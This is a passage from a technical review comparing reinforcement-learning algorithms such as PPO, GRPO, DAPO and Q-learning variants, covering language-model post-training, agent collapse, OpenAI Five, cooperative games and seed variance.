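If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but estimates advantages differently.

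GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have since largely abandoned critics, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. A language model's critic is often another network about as large as the model itself, whereas the robot's critic needs almost no memory or compute.

GRPO's baseline also has weaknesses. If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A correct step in a wrong answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake. GRPO therefore avoids the problems of a bad critic, but is not necessarily better than PPO with a good one. In the AIME experiments it scored 35.8, far above unmodified PPO but below VC-PPO. With longer answers allowed, it scored 38.9 against VC-PPO's 48.8.

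### Rare tokens and the upper clip limit

GRPO removes the critic but keeps the clip range, which limits rare actions more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the same bias in text, where the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. In the first runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers became nearly identical, leaving GRPO little to compare.

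*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, on the grounds that a looser lower limit would push rare tokens towards zero. If a token's probability grew to the limit in every round, it would take 16 rounds instead of 22 to go from 0.01 to 0.5. Entropy stayed higher with the change, but the gain in accuracy was modest. The table gives the AIME scores as *DAPO* added its changes one at a time:

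| Change, in order | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The clip limit accounts for 2 of the 20 points, though its share could differ if the changes were added in another order. The largest gain came from replacing prompts that gave no learning signal.

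### Measuring the change in probability

A higher limit still depends on the ratio, which can be a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare two changes:

| Token's probability | Ratio | Inside 0.8 to 1.2? | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | no | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | yes | 0.19 |

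Because PPO clips according to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, it can block a small change in the probability of a rare token while allowing a much larger change in that of a likely token. An alternative, DPPO, uses the absolute difference between the two probabilities and removes a token's gradient when its probability has already moved too far in the direction of the update. This difference is a rough estimate of the divergence over the whole vocabulary, which would take too much memory to compute. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results.

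The stability test used 1,460 maths problems that the starting model could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods that did not limit how much the policy could change collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%. The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, which had a negative advantage and had cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilised training.

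In a further test, Qi and colleagues removed one or both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both worked best, which complicates *DAPO*'s argument for raising only the upper limit. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning fast at first, but entropy then collapsed. *BandPO* (2026) similarly calculates a separate clip range from each token's probability, much as Trust Region-Guided PPO does for shorter lists of actions.

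With large language models, one program usually generates the text and another computes the gradients, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The ratio may then differ from 1 before any learning, especially for rare tokens. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities with the training program to hide the difference. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training collapsed when they measured the policy change from these recomputed values, but not when they used the generating program's probabilities.

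### Doing without clipping

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) replace the clipped objective with the parabola from Simple Policy Optimization, which pulls a ratio back once it has gone too far. They trained 80 models on maths problems, varying how many times each batch was reused. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Training with the parabola stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, though rewards rose more slowly at first.

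The parabola was also tested in RLHF with a critic-free method. Clipping lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 47.0, while the parabola lowered it to 55.6. Scores on general ability tests fell by 12–16% with clipping and by 4–5% with the parabola.

This is good evidence for using the parabola when a program reuses data heavily. If each batch gets a single gradient step, the two objectives have the same gradient, so the parabola has no advantage. The parabola also does not solve the problem with rare tokens, because it peaks at the same ratio for every token, and a token with probability 0.01 still has its peak at a probability of 0.012.

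### Collapse in search agents

GRPO's equal treatment of all tokens causes more trouble when the model acts as an agent, for example by writing a search query, reading the results and then searching again or answering. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four such agents with GRPO, using models of 3 and 7 billion weights, and training collapsed within 300 steps in all four.

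In these experiments, correct answers became less likely even while the average reward was still rising. Wrong answers often began with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of the first searches in wrong answers retrieved the same documents as those in correct ones. GRPO penalised these searches along with the later mistakes, and this also made correct answers less likely. As the probabilities fell, the gradients grew, which made the probabilities fall faster. Entropy rose sharply before training collapsed. Penalising reductions in the probability of good answers prevented collapse in all four settings.

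Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which PPO stayed comparatively stable on such tasks, but did not rerun it. PPO's greater stability may come from its critic, which can in principle give a good search credit even when the final answer is wrong. However, GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse beat PPO by about one percentage point in three of the four pairings and lost by eight in the other. GRPO could therefore still be the better choice for a short run with frequent checkpoints.

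### Two ways to fail at shopping

PPO-based agents can collapse as well. Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C³*, trained a model to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. One agent used PPO with an added penalty at each turn for invalid actions or repeated queries. Another used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that rescales each kind of reward separately. The table shows their success on 500 tasks before and after the decline:

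| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with turn-level penalties | 69.0% | 11.2% |
| GDPO | 68.8% | 40.2% |

The PPO agent began writing reasoning that never ended in an action. The share of replies cut off at the length limit rose from 0.2% to 86.2%, and the average number of completed turns fell from 18.9 to 7.7. Invalid actions, which the penalty was meant to prevent, stayed fairly steady. The GDPO agent instead stopped before buying anything.

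These results do not show that PPO is less stable than critic-free training. Jian and colleagues give no score from late in training for PPO without the turn-level penalties, so the penalties may have caused the larger fall. Their own remedy leaves the reward unchanged and instead reverses the sign of the advantage for tokens in bad actions that received a positive one. With this correction, success fell only from 66.2% to 60.8% with PPO and from 71.4% to 70.0% with GDPO.

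An agent's turn is also a natural high-level action. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, in one search-agent run, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values within an episode. Their method passes credit back one turn at a time, then makes smaller adjustments for individual tokens. As with skills, credit for a distant reward then passes through far fewer decisions.

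The method also uses the probability ratio of the whole turn, which is the product of its tokens' ratios and can easily leave the clip range when a turn is long. It improved on strong baselines in search, tool-use and automation tasks.

### The return of the critic

By late 2026, published practice varied on whether to use a critic. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide for people with one or a few graphics processors, is built around GRPO and its variants. Other recent systems use critics again, and Wei and colleagues used more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models, to test when a critic is worthwhile.

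One study compared critic-based and group-based advantages under the same policy objective. On maths problems, the best critic-based version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO, which uses group-based advantages, matched or beat every critic-based version at 1,024 answers or more. For agents doing tasks in a computer terminal, critic-based versions led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods were level at 2,048.

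Their explanation is that a critic makes the gradient less noisy but slightly wrong in direction. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, and $\nu$ measures its noise, then a batch of $B$ episodes gives an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while group comparison gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. The critic's gradient is better with 100 episodes, at 0.57 against 0.30, but worse with 10,000, at 0.80 against 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500 episodes. Longer episodes generally moved this crossover to larger batches.

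Critics saved the most computation when batches were small. In the terminal tasks, a critic-based run with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO at 512 using about a quarter of the processor time. At 2,048, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less processor time to reach the same level. The comparison somewhat favours critics, because they were trained before the main run and could see reference solutions or the hidden tests. The terminal results also come from one training seed per setting.

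### What applies to short action lists

The lessons about the critic also apply to robots. If a robot starts from a trained policy, such as one that imitates people, its critic should be trained on observed returns before PPO changes the policy. Otherwise a poor critic can undo good behaviour in the first few rounds. The right $\lambda$ depends on how many decisions separate an action from its reward, regardless of how many actions are available.

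Large drops in the probability of common actions matter as much with three choices as with 100,000, especially when a skill needs many correct moves in a row. When there are few choices, early stopping based on the exact KL divergence can limit these drops.

The higher upper clip limit is less relevant when there are only three actions with similar starting probabilities, because there is no long tail of rare alternatives. A controller with hundreds of skills might have one. A KL penalty towards the starting model helps only if that model already behaves well. If the starting policy is uniform, the penalty is the same as an entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

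Group comparison needs several attempts from the same starting state, which are easy to get with a prompt or a simulator that can reset exactly, but hard with a real robot. Dropping the critic also saves very little memory when the networks are small. In Wei and colleagues' simulated half cheetah, a continuous task with 200-step episodes, critics that relied mostly on observed returns still beat group comparison at 65,536 episodes per update. For long tasks with small networks, PPO should normally keep its critic.

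## Why PPO became the usual choice, and how it compares with the alternatives

PPO was popular long before language model developers began to drop its critic. OpenAI made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm soon after publishing it, and people still choose it for much the same reasons, some of which are better supported than others. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), which trains a policy to choose test inputs for an unknown system, lists simple implementation, efficiency and little need for tuning, and reports that PPO was the most stable algorithm in early trials.

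### Convenience and habit

PPO is simpler to implement than TRPO, but harder to implement than deep Q-learning (DQN). *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows et al., 2024) rates DQN as easy to implement and PPO as medium, and *Learning to Play* calls PPO's implementation complicated. Most users avoid this difficulty by using a library, although the library's implementation details can matter as much as PPO's objective.

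PPO also handles both discrete and continuous actions. DQN estimates a value for every action and picks the highest. *Distributions as Actions* (He, Mahmood and White, 2025) explains that this suits discrete actions, because a program can compare them all, while policy gradients work for either kind. Someone using Rainbow, an improved DQN, on Atari games would have to switch to a continuous method such as TD3 for robots. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual learning rates of these two algorithms differ by a factor of 16, and most of their other settings differ too. With PPO, only the policy's output layer has to change, although its usual settings also differ between Atari and robots. This is convenient for people who maintain libraries, and for robots that must choose both a skill and a speed, but it is no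 reason to expect better results from PPO when all the actions are discrete.

Parallel simulation gave PPO a more substantial advantage. Newer simulators run thousands of copies of an environment on one graphics processor, and training is fastest when the learning runs on the same processor. DQN traditionally keeps about a million past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. In Craftax, each observation contains about 8,000 numbers, so Gallici and colleagues estimate that such a buffer would take up about 30 gigabytes. PPO stores only the current rollout. The developers of these simulators therefore mainly supplied PPO and an older policy gradient method, A2C, as ready-made baselines.

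Library support then reinforced the choice. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which controls industrial air compressors, reports that the popular library RLlib now mainly supports PPO and soft actor-critic for continuous control. In that application, PPO learned faster and more steadily than soft actor-critic, even after soft actor-critic was tuned. But libraries tend to maintain the algorithms people use, and researchers tend to compare new methods with whatever their library contains, so an algorithm can stay the usual choice without being the best one.

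### OpenAI Five

PPO's most prominent early success was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game *Dota 2* in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one network each controlled a character. Each copy made about 20,000 decisions per game, typically choosing from 8,000 to 80,000 available actions each time. Fixed scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items, but no high-level controller chose a strategy.

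The agent won both games against the champions. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. All the games drew from a pool of 17 of the 117 characters.

Early in the project, the team considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning, and evolutionary methods, and PPO was the first to show progress. They report no later comparison at full scale. The result shows that PPO can handle a huge discrete problem, but not that the alternatives would have failed.

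Training also took enormous resources. It lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Each batch contained up to 2.9 million time steps. Besides winning, the reward included signals such as collecting resources and characters dying, which Berner and colleagues considered important for learning.

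The final OpenAI Five system used each sample about once, so it made little use of PPO's ability to learn from the same data several times. In small experiments on early training, using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the agent from becoming competent. Clipping may still have helped, because workers collected data with slightly older policies, but the team reports no test without it.

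A second run, started from scratch with the final code, took two months and a fifth of the original's computation. The resulting agent won over 98% of games against the original agent, so the success was repeatable, though two runs are little evidence of how much results vary.

The experiments also showed that resuming training with a longer discounting horizon raised the win rate, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. Six minutes is about 2,700 decisions, so with enough data PPO can evidently learn from consequences that far away without a hierarchy.

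### Cooperative games

For several years, researchers who trained teams of agents mostly preferred off-policy methods because they believed PPO needed too much data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested this belief on four benchmarks, all with discrete actions. In the paper's multi-agent version of PPO, called MAPPO, each policy receives only what its own agent can observe, but the critic also receives information about the whole game. The critic is used only in training, so the agents can still act separately afterwards.

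The main rival was QMix, which learns action values for each agent and combines them into a value for the team. Yu and colleagues reimplemented QMix and searched as many settings for it as for PPO. The table gives some of their results over six seeds, as median win rates for StarCraft battles and average success rates for football:

| Task | MAPPO | QMix |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, "corridor" | 100.0% | 84.4% |
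| StarCraft, "MMM2" | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| StarCraft, "6h vs 8z" | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| Football, three against one | 88.0% | 8.1% |
| Football, hard counterattack | 77.4% | 3.2% |

MAPPO's largest leads are partly due to QMix being a weak baseline. CDS, an off-policy method with an extra reward, scored 76.6% and 58.4% on the two football tasks, below MAPPO but far above QMix. In the card game Hanabi, MAPPO and two forms of Q-learning all averaged between 23.8 and 23.9 points with two players, and MAPPO led by about one point with five. The other methods' Hanabi scores came from an earlier paper, so that comparison did not control for tuning.

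MAPPO achieved these results with about as much data as its rivals, which is good evidence against the old belief, at least for cooperative games. But its settings were unusual. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 epochs on hard tasks, a clip range below 0.2 and a large batch. Using the whole batch as a single minibatch gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. They also rescaled the critic's targets, which often improved performance and never reduced it.

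Yu and colleagues suspect that large changes to one agent's policy disrupt what the others are learning. The same problem arises when a high-level controller and its skills learn together, so their settings are worth trying there too, although they did not test hierarchies.

### What the first Atari results showed

The 2017 paper had made a narrower claim for PPO on Atari. Schulman and colleagues compared it with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that also learns from a replay buffer. Each algorithm played 49 games for 40 million frames, with three runs per game. The paper counted how many games each algorithm won:

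| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure favours fast learning, and the second favours good final policies. PPO clearly beat A2C on both, even though the other algorithms' settings had been tuned for this benchmark. The difference between PPO and ACER is less clear. If the two were equally good and each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 28 to 19 about 24% of the time.

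Counting wins also hides their size, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one. ACER beat PPO by 98.9 to 94.6 in Boxing and by 37,802 to 2,933 in Gopher, while PPO beat ACER by 9,929 to 50 in Kangaroo.

The 2017 comparison did not include DQN or Rainbow, so it could not show that PPO was the best method for Atari. The Rainbow paper also left out PPO. Schulman and colleagues reasonably concluded that PPO performed about as well as ACER and was much simpler.

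### Learning action values instead

Comparisons of PPO with value-based methods should distinguish how much data each method needs, how long it takes to train, and how good its final policy is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting environment steps and elapsed time separately for this reason.

PPO usually uses data less efficiently than the alternatives. Fujimoto and colleagues write that policy gradient methods often need more data than methods built for one kind of task. They trained several methods on 57 Atari games for 10 million frames, a quarter of the 2017 budget, with ten seeds and default settings for the established methods. Their own value-based method, MR.Q, beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow across the benchmark. The model-based DreamerV3 did better still, but with 40 times as many weights as MR.Q. A short budget suits methods that reuse old data, so these results do not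 show which method would do best with unlimited play.

PPO used to have a large advantage in training time. Gallici and colleagues report that Rainbow needs about three days per Atari game, while PPO took 2.5 hours in their tests. Their parallelised Q-network (PQN) took one hour.

PQN achieves this speed by collecting data much as PPO does. Many copies of the environment run at once, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The program trains on the fresh batch, if necessary for several epochs, and then discards it. The target for each action value combines observed rewards with the network's own predictions:

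$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)\Big]$$

Suppose the delivery robot receives no reward now, the target for its next step is 0.9, and the best action at that next step has an estimated value of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.65$, the $\lambda$ that worked best on Atari, the target for the current step is $0.99 \times (0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.8) = 0.856$.

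PQN has no probability ratio, clip range or separate critic. Layer normalisation keeps it stable without a replay buffer or the slowly updated second network that DQN uses for its targets. When Gallici and colleagues added a million-step buffer, final performance was the same but training took six times as long. Fast parallel training is therefore no longer a reason to prefer PPO to Q-learning.

On a representative set of ten Atari games, PQN also learned from less data than PPO and finished with a higher score. In Craftax, the two took about the same time and scored nearly the same, with PQN reaching 16% of the maximum and PPO 15.3%. PQN beat MAPPO in StarCraft battles and needed much less data in Hanabi. These results come from PQN's inventors, and the Atari tests used only three seeds, but the range of tasks makes PQN a serious alternative for discrete actions. Mayor and colleagues found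 that PQN responds differently from PPO to extra parallel data, so advice about PPO's rollouts may not apply to it.

### Comparisons on single applications

Studies of single applications give conflicting results, often because of how the researchers set up the comparison. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO and DQN agents trained to defend a simulated computer network. The best PPO agent averaged −48 and the best DQN agent −108, even though the search covered 486 combinations of settings for DQN and only 162 for PPO. However, DQN's replay buffer held at most 300 steps, or fewer than ten episodes. Two of the three best DQN results used the largest buffer, so a buffer of the usual, larger size might have narrowed the gap.

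*ROAM* (2026) found the opposite in a task that involved defending power grids from attackers. DQN trained up to 4.5 times faster than PPO, because PPO's fresh rollouts took longer to collect as the simulated grid grew. DQN also performed better during training, but this does not show how the two final policies compare. PPO was still choosing almost evenly among its actions during training, and its final policy behaved very differently with the randomness turned off.

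*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant comparison for high-level decisions. Its controller chooses a genetic algorithm's population size from a short list of powers of two while the algorithm runs. Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values, learned policies about as good as one derived from theory. PPO never found an effective policy, even after an automated search over its settings.

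Double DQN had help from a constant shift in its rewards, adapted to the problem to encourage exploration. A downward shift can do this by making the actions already tried look worse than untried ones. PPO gains less from such a shift because its critic learns to predict the change and subtracts it. Double DQN also worked without discounting, which suited episodes of very different lengths, but PPO's gradient became too noisy without it. The study is good evidence that PPO can be the wrong choice for a controller with few options, though it covers only one kind of problem.

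PPO's advantage in elapsed time also depends on the set-up. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that PPO often reached good performance on simulated robots sooner than soft actor-critic and the model-based TD-MPC2, but PPO ran in 2,048 parallel environments while the others used their default configurations.

### Is PPO stable across seeds?

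Claims that PPO is stable often refer to its limited policy updates or smooth learning curves. Whether another random seed would give a similar result matters just as much to someone training an agent, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Bounomodes* (2025), where an agent searches an area for anomalies, PPO learned faster than DQN at first but collapsed at the end of both training runs. *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS* (2025) reports that only some of ten PPO runs reached the maximum score on CartPole, a simple task with two actions. However, that paper promotes a rival method, and its PPO settings may have been poor.

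MAPPO's strong averages also hide some variation. On the StarCraft map "3s5z vs 3s6z", its median win rate was 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Six runs would have about that spread if five won 84% of their games and the sixth won none. QMix's median on this map was slightly lower, at 82.8%, but its standard deviation was only 5.3 points.

Many studies use too few seeds to measure such differences. The 2017 paper used three, Tholl and colleagues used five, and Yu and colleagues used between three and ten. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm, identical except for their seeds, into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms.

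A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose algorithm A has a true average score of 110 and algorithm B has 100, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that B looks better is:

| Seeds per algorithm | Chance that the worse algorithm looks better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 3% |

To address this problem, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended reporting confidence intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Pooling runs from many tasks can make these estimates more reliable. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) followed this practice with five runs on each of 16 games.

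The interquartile mean is less sensitive to luck, but it can also hide rare failures. Suppose eight runs score 0, 80, 82, 84, 84, 86, 88 and 90. The ordinary mean is about 74, while the interquartile mean is 84 because it leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores. The interquartile mean may be better for comparing typical performance, but someone who can do only one run needs to know about the zero. Plotting the individual runs, as *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* does, makes such failures visible.

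The evidence does not support calling PPO stable without naming the task and the settings. It can be more or less reliable than the alternatives, depending on the application.

### When each method fits

PPO is most attractive when simulation takes little compute, the list of actions is of moderate length, and rewards are frequent. PPO discards each rollout after training on it, which matters less when new ones take little compute to generate, and frequent rewards let it learn something from most rollouts. OpenAI Five shows that PPO can also handle long action lists, but it used a batch size that few projects have the compute for. Even where conditions suit PPO, PQN is worth testing against it if all the actions are discrete.

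When data is slow or difficult to collect, as with a real robot or a slow simulator, a method that reuses old data is usually a better starting point than PPO. High-level controllers often have this problem because each decision takes many environment steps. If the controller's skills are fixed, stored decisions do not go out of date, and a form of DQN is a natural candidate.

PPO is also a poor fit if the only data are logs of past behaviour, because it needs fresh experience. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses 52 Atari environments to compare several methods that can learn from such logs. The choice among them matters. On Alien, plain imitation of the logged actions and conservative Q-learning, which avoids overestimating untried actions, had normalised scores of about 1.2, while BCQ, another offline form of Q-learning, scored 0.26.

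Changing algorithms helps less when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must make many correct moves before its first reward. A successful run can score thousands, but in the 2017 comparison PPO averaged 42 points and ACER and A2C scored almost nothing. PQN also did worst on games that are hard to explore, and Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q is not equipped for them. An agent that never finds a reward needs intermediate rewards, demonstrations or suitable skills, whichever algorithm it uses.

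A replay buffer helps an agent learn from a rare reward or penalty once it has found one. DQN can train on the stored event many times, whereas PPO discards it after a few epochs. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives this as a reason why DQN could learn more easily from rare, large penalties. Its evidence is limited because most results come from a single seed and DQN collapsed under some reward settings.
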